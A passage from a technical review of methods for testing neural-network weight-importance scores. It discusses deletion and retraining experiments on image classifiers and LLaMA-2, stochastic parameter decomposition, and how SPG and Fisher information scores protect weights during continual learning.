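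Neither ROAR nor ROAD removes the effect of the deletions' shape. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network, yet in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) it improved the heatmaps' results in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the kind of blur and on whether the test was ROAR or ROAD. Deleting pixels according to a blurred heatmap tends to remove solid patches, which lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71.0 per cent accuracy when half the pixels were missing at random, but only 28.2 per cent when the missing half was a single random rectangle.

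Without retraining, scattered deletions can do more harm than connected ones. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) found that masking random pixels at first reduced a classifier's performance faster than masking the connected regions chosen by Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method. Masking random pixels within those regions did more damage than either.

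The pattern of deletion could matter for weights as well. In LLaMA-2, the highest-scored weights cluster in particular rows and columns, so deleting them removes much of a few dimensions, while deleting the same number of random weights from the same matrix slightly damages every dimension. This difference remains even when the random weights are matched to the highest-scored ones by matrix and size.

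### Retraining after removing weights

Retraining can help show whether deleted weights held an ability or only gave the network access to it. Zhang and colleagues set the highest-scored 1 per cent of weights in the smaller LLaMA-2 model to zero and trained the model on Chinese text. They froze the deleted weights at zero in one copy and let them change in another. In a third copy, they zeroed and froze the lowest-scored 1 per cent instead. The table gives perplexity on English text.

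| Chinese training samples | Highest-scored removed, frozen | Highest-scored removed, trainable | Lowest-scored removed, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 | 158,431 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| 50,000 | 12,455 | 31.6 | 29.0 |
| 200,000 | 5,302 | 449 | 488 |

The trainable copy had recovered almost completely after 2,000 samples. Its English then got worse because it was training only on Chinese, as the similar rise in the third copy shows. The final figures of 5,302 and 449 are therefore a poor measure of the recovery.

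A model could hardly learn English from 2,000 samples of Chinese, so most of its knowledge of English must have survived in the other 99 per cent of its weights, even though its perplexity had risen above four million. The deleted weights were essential for using that knowledge, but the test gives little reason to think they stored it.

The frozen copy relearned Chinese, reaching a perplexity of 6.2, but its English did not recover. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the deleted region encodes an ability shared across languages that other weights cannot easily replace. Alternatively, the other weights may have been capable of replacing it, but adapted only to Chinese because the retraining used no other language. Retraining the frozen copy on both languages would help decide between these explanations.

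*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* also keeps deleted weights frozen during retraining. It uses "neurons" to mean single weights, which it ranks by size. It deletes one tenth of the ranking at a time from three image classifiers, retrains the remaining weights for 20 passes through the data, and runs ten controls with random deletions. On CIFAR-10, two of the three, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, stayed near the chance accuracy of 10 per cent after losing the largest tenth of their weights, but recovered after losing any other tenth. The lasting damage came from deleting a narrow band around the largest 0.1 per cent. The networks recovered almost fully after losing other parts of the top tenth.

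The paper gives conflicting accounts of how far accuracy falls when the large weights are removed, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that a few large weights are irreplaceable. According to the abstract, accuracy is 10 to 20 per cent below the intact level, which is far from a collapse to chance. In another passage, it is level with the random controls, which would mean the large weights are no harder to replace than others. The paper also gives no measure of variation between runs.

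If the collapse is real, it may come from pruning the batch normalisation multipliers, the learned numbers that scale each channel. These usually start at 1, far above most filter weights. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 of them, roughly 0.04 per cent of its weights. The paper does not specify whether its ranking includes them. If it does, freezing them at zero would block the signal, and retraining the other weights could not restore it.

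### Contributions that redundancy hides

Deleting a weight that contributes to a network's output may do no harm if another weight can compensate for it. Retraining makes such contributions harder to detect because the remaining weights can learn to compensate for the deleted one. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy under ROAR may not fall until every copy of some information has been removed.

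Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) proposed a definition of importance that takes account of many combinations of deletions, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece is a matrix formed by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a given input, every piece gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

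m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, one with g = 0.6 keeps at least 60 per cent of its strength, and one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. The importances are right if the network's output stays about the same for every possible combination of r values.

Measuring g directly would take too much computation, so the method trains small networks to predict it. One part of the training loss penalises changes in the output when the pieces shrink at random. Another penalises high values of g, since otherwise the networks could assign full importance to every piece and the output would never change.

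Shrinking pieces by random amounts can reveal importance that a single zeroing test misses. Suppose two pieces back each other up, so that deleting either one alone does nothing. If both had an importance of zero, some random draws would shrink both and spoil the output, so at least one must have a high importance. Now suppose two pieces cancel each other out. Deleting both does nothing, so pruning them as a group would make them look useless. Shrinking one to 20 per cent and the other to 90 per cent stops them from cancelling out and shows that the output is sensitive to them.

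The definition also applies to one input at a time, so an average over a whole test set can easily hide a piece's importance. If a piece is essential for 1 per cent of test images, deleting it may lower overall accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

Causal importance measures how much the network depends on each piece, which can differ from how much that piece contributes. If two pieces are perfect backups for each other, the penalty is lowest when one scores 1 and the other scores 0. Which piece scores 1 is arbitrary, and the piece that scores 0 may make half of the pair's contribution in the intact network.

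Random sampling can also miss harmful combinations. If the output fails only when ten particular pieces all shrink below a tenth of their strength, one draw has a 1 in 10 billion chance of finding the failure. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a successor that also searches for damaging combinations. It applies the successor to a whole language model, but neither method scores individual weights.

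A researcher with an ordinary importance score can test a group of weights in networks that are already missing other weights. Suppose deleting the lowest-scored tenth lowers accuracy by 1 point, and deleting a random tenth of the other weights lowers it by 10. If deleting both lowers it by 30 points, the lowest-scored weights matter much more once other weights are missing. The researcher should repeat this with many random tenths, and with a matched random group in place of the lowest-scored one, because most groups of weights interact to some extent. Shrinking weights by random amounts instead of deleting them would also help find groups whose effects cancel out.

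### Scores for protecting weights

Some importance scores are not meant to predict the effect of deletion. Wang and Wang illustrate this with a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, while the weight times the input measures what the input adds to the output. Masking inputs favours the second measure, even though the first is a correct measure of sensitivity to small changes.

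The same mismatch affects the pruning test that Konishi and colleagues ran on SPG's scores. An example with two weights and invented values shows how much the answers can differ.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.01 | 2 |
| Size of gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Estimated effect of deletion | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Estimated effect of a change of 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

If the two weights are in the same layer and the average gradient there is zero, SPG gives weight A the higher score, which would be a mistake by the standard of a deletion test.

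A deletion test also uses only the order of the scores, not their size. If every SPG score were halved, the ranking and the pruning results would stay the same, but a weight that had scored 0.9 would receive 55 per cent of its usual update instead of 10. Scores could therefore do perfectly in the three-way comparison and still protect the old tasks badly.

The more direct evidence for SPG's score comes from using it. Konishi and colleagues replaced the score with Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation uses, and left the rest of SPG unchanged. On five datasets of dissimilar tasks, average accuracy after the last task fell from 61.8 to 54.4 per cent. Putting SPG's score into elastic weight consolidation raised that method's average from 45.1 to 54.6 per cent. A network with no protection averaged 42.8 per cent. On similar tasks, SPG did about as well with either score, averaging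 87.4 per cent with its own and 87.1 per cent with Fisher information.

Less forgetting explains only part of SPG's advantage on dissimilar tasks. By the end of training, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 4.0 points with SPG's own score and 7.5 points with Fisher information. The rest of the advantage came from learning new tasks better. Just after learning a task, SPG was on average 7.5 points more accurate than a separate network trained only on that task, compared with 3.4 points for the version with Fisher information. On TinyImageNet-10, SPG forgot more than the Fisher version but still finished with higher accuracy. A score used to protect weights must also leave the right ones free to change, and a deletion test on the first task cannot measure how well the network will learn the next one.

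These experiments do not isolate the quality of the ranking, because the two scores also differ in scale and in how they treat different layers. Training with SPG's scores shuffled within each layer would be a useful control. If the shuffled scores protected the old tasks equally well, the benefit would come from how much SPG slows learning in each layer, regardless of which weights it slows. Konishi and colleagues also did not run their pruning test on Fisher information, so their results do not show whether the score that does better in pruning also does better in training.

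Zhang and colleagues froze the highest-scored 5 per cent of LLaMA-2's weights while training it on 100,000 Arabic sentences, to test whether this protected its performance in other languages. Final perplexity was 90.8 on Chinese and 18.8 on English, compared with 563.4 and 20.6 when every weight was trained. Arabic perplexity was about 3.6 either way. With a learning rate ten times lower, freezing made little difference.

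The large improvement in Chinese from freezing these weights suggests that changes to them caused much of the forgetting. But the experiment compares freezing them only with training all the weights, and freezing any 5 per cent might reduce forgetting somewhat. The experiment needs two more runs, one that freezes the lowest-scored 5 per cent and one that freezes random weights matched by matrix.

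### Testing with small changes of equal size

A test better suited to protective scores would repeat the three-way comparison but change every selected weight by the same small amount instead of deleting it. A sensible amount is the typical distance weights move when the network learns a second task without protection. The random set should still match the targeted one by layer, but matching by weight size matters less because every weight changes by the same amount.

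The direction of the changes affects what the test measures. Suppose each of 10,000 weights has a gradient of size 0.001 and a curvature of 0.1, and each is moved by 0.01. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the loss, the predicted rise from the gradients is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the directions are random, the gradient effects cancel on average, and the predicted average rise from the curvature is ½ × 0.1 × 0.01² × 10,000 = 0.05. A test with random directions therefore mainly measures how well a score reflects curvature, while a test in which every move raises the loss also measures how well it reflects gradients.

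If SPG's score finds the weights most sensitive to small changes, moving the highest-scored weights in the direction that increases the loss should do more damage than moving matched random ones, and moving the lowest-scored should do less. This should hold on new examples and for weights close to zero. Fisher information should do relatively better when the directions are random. The |w·g| score should lose some of the advantage it has in deletion tests, because a weight's size no longer determines how much it changes. If Fisher information did better under both kinds of movement, SPG's better results in training would probably come from the scale of its scores or from how it divides protection among the layers.

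The study of high-weight neurons made a related comparison using weight size as the score. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10 per cent of weights lowered accuracy by 45.2 points. Changing a random 10 per cent this way lowered it by 6.3 points, and changing the smallest 10 per cent lowered it by 1.3. Since the changes were equal, large weights seem to be more sensitive as well as bigger. If so, a score that ignores weight size may miss something useful even when it is meant to protect weights. However, the random weights were not matched by layer, so the large ones may have come from more sensitive layers. The order was also less clear in ResNet-50 on a second dataset, where changing the smallest weights did about twice as much damage as changing random ones.

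Real training moves some weights much further than others, so the changes that a new task causes are also worth testing. The researcher can train an unprotected copy of the network on the second task, then transfer the new values of only the highest-scored 10 per cent of weights into the original network. If this harms performance on the first task much more than transferring the new values of a matched random 10 per cent, the highest-scored weights are ones whose movement causes forgetting.
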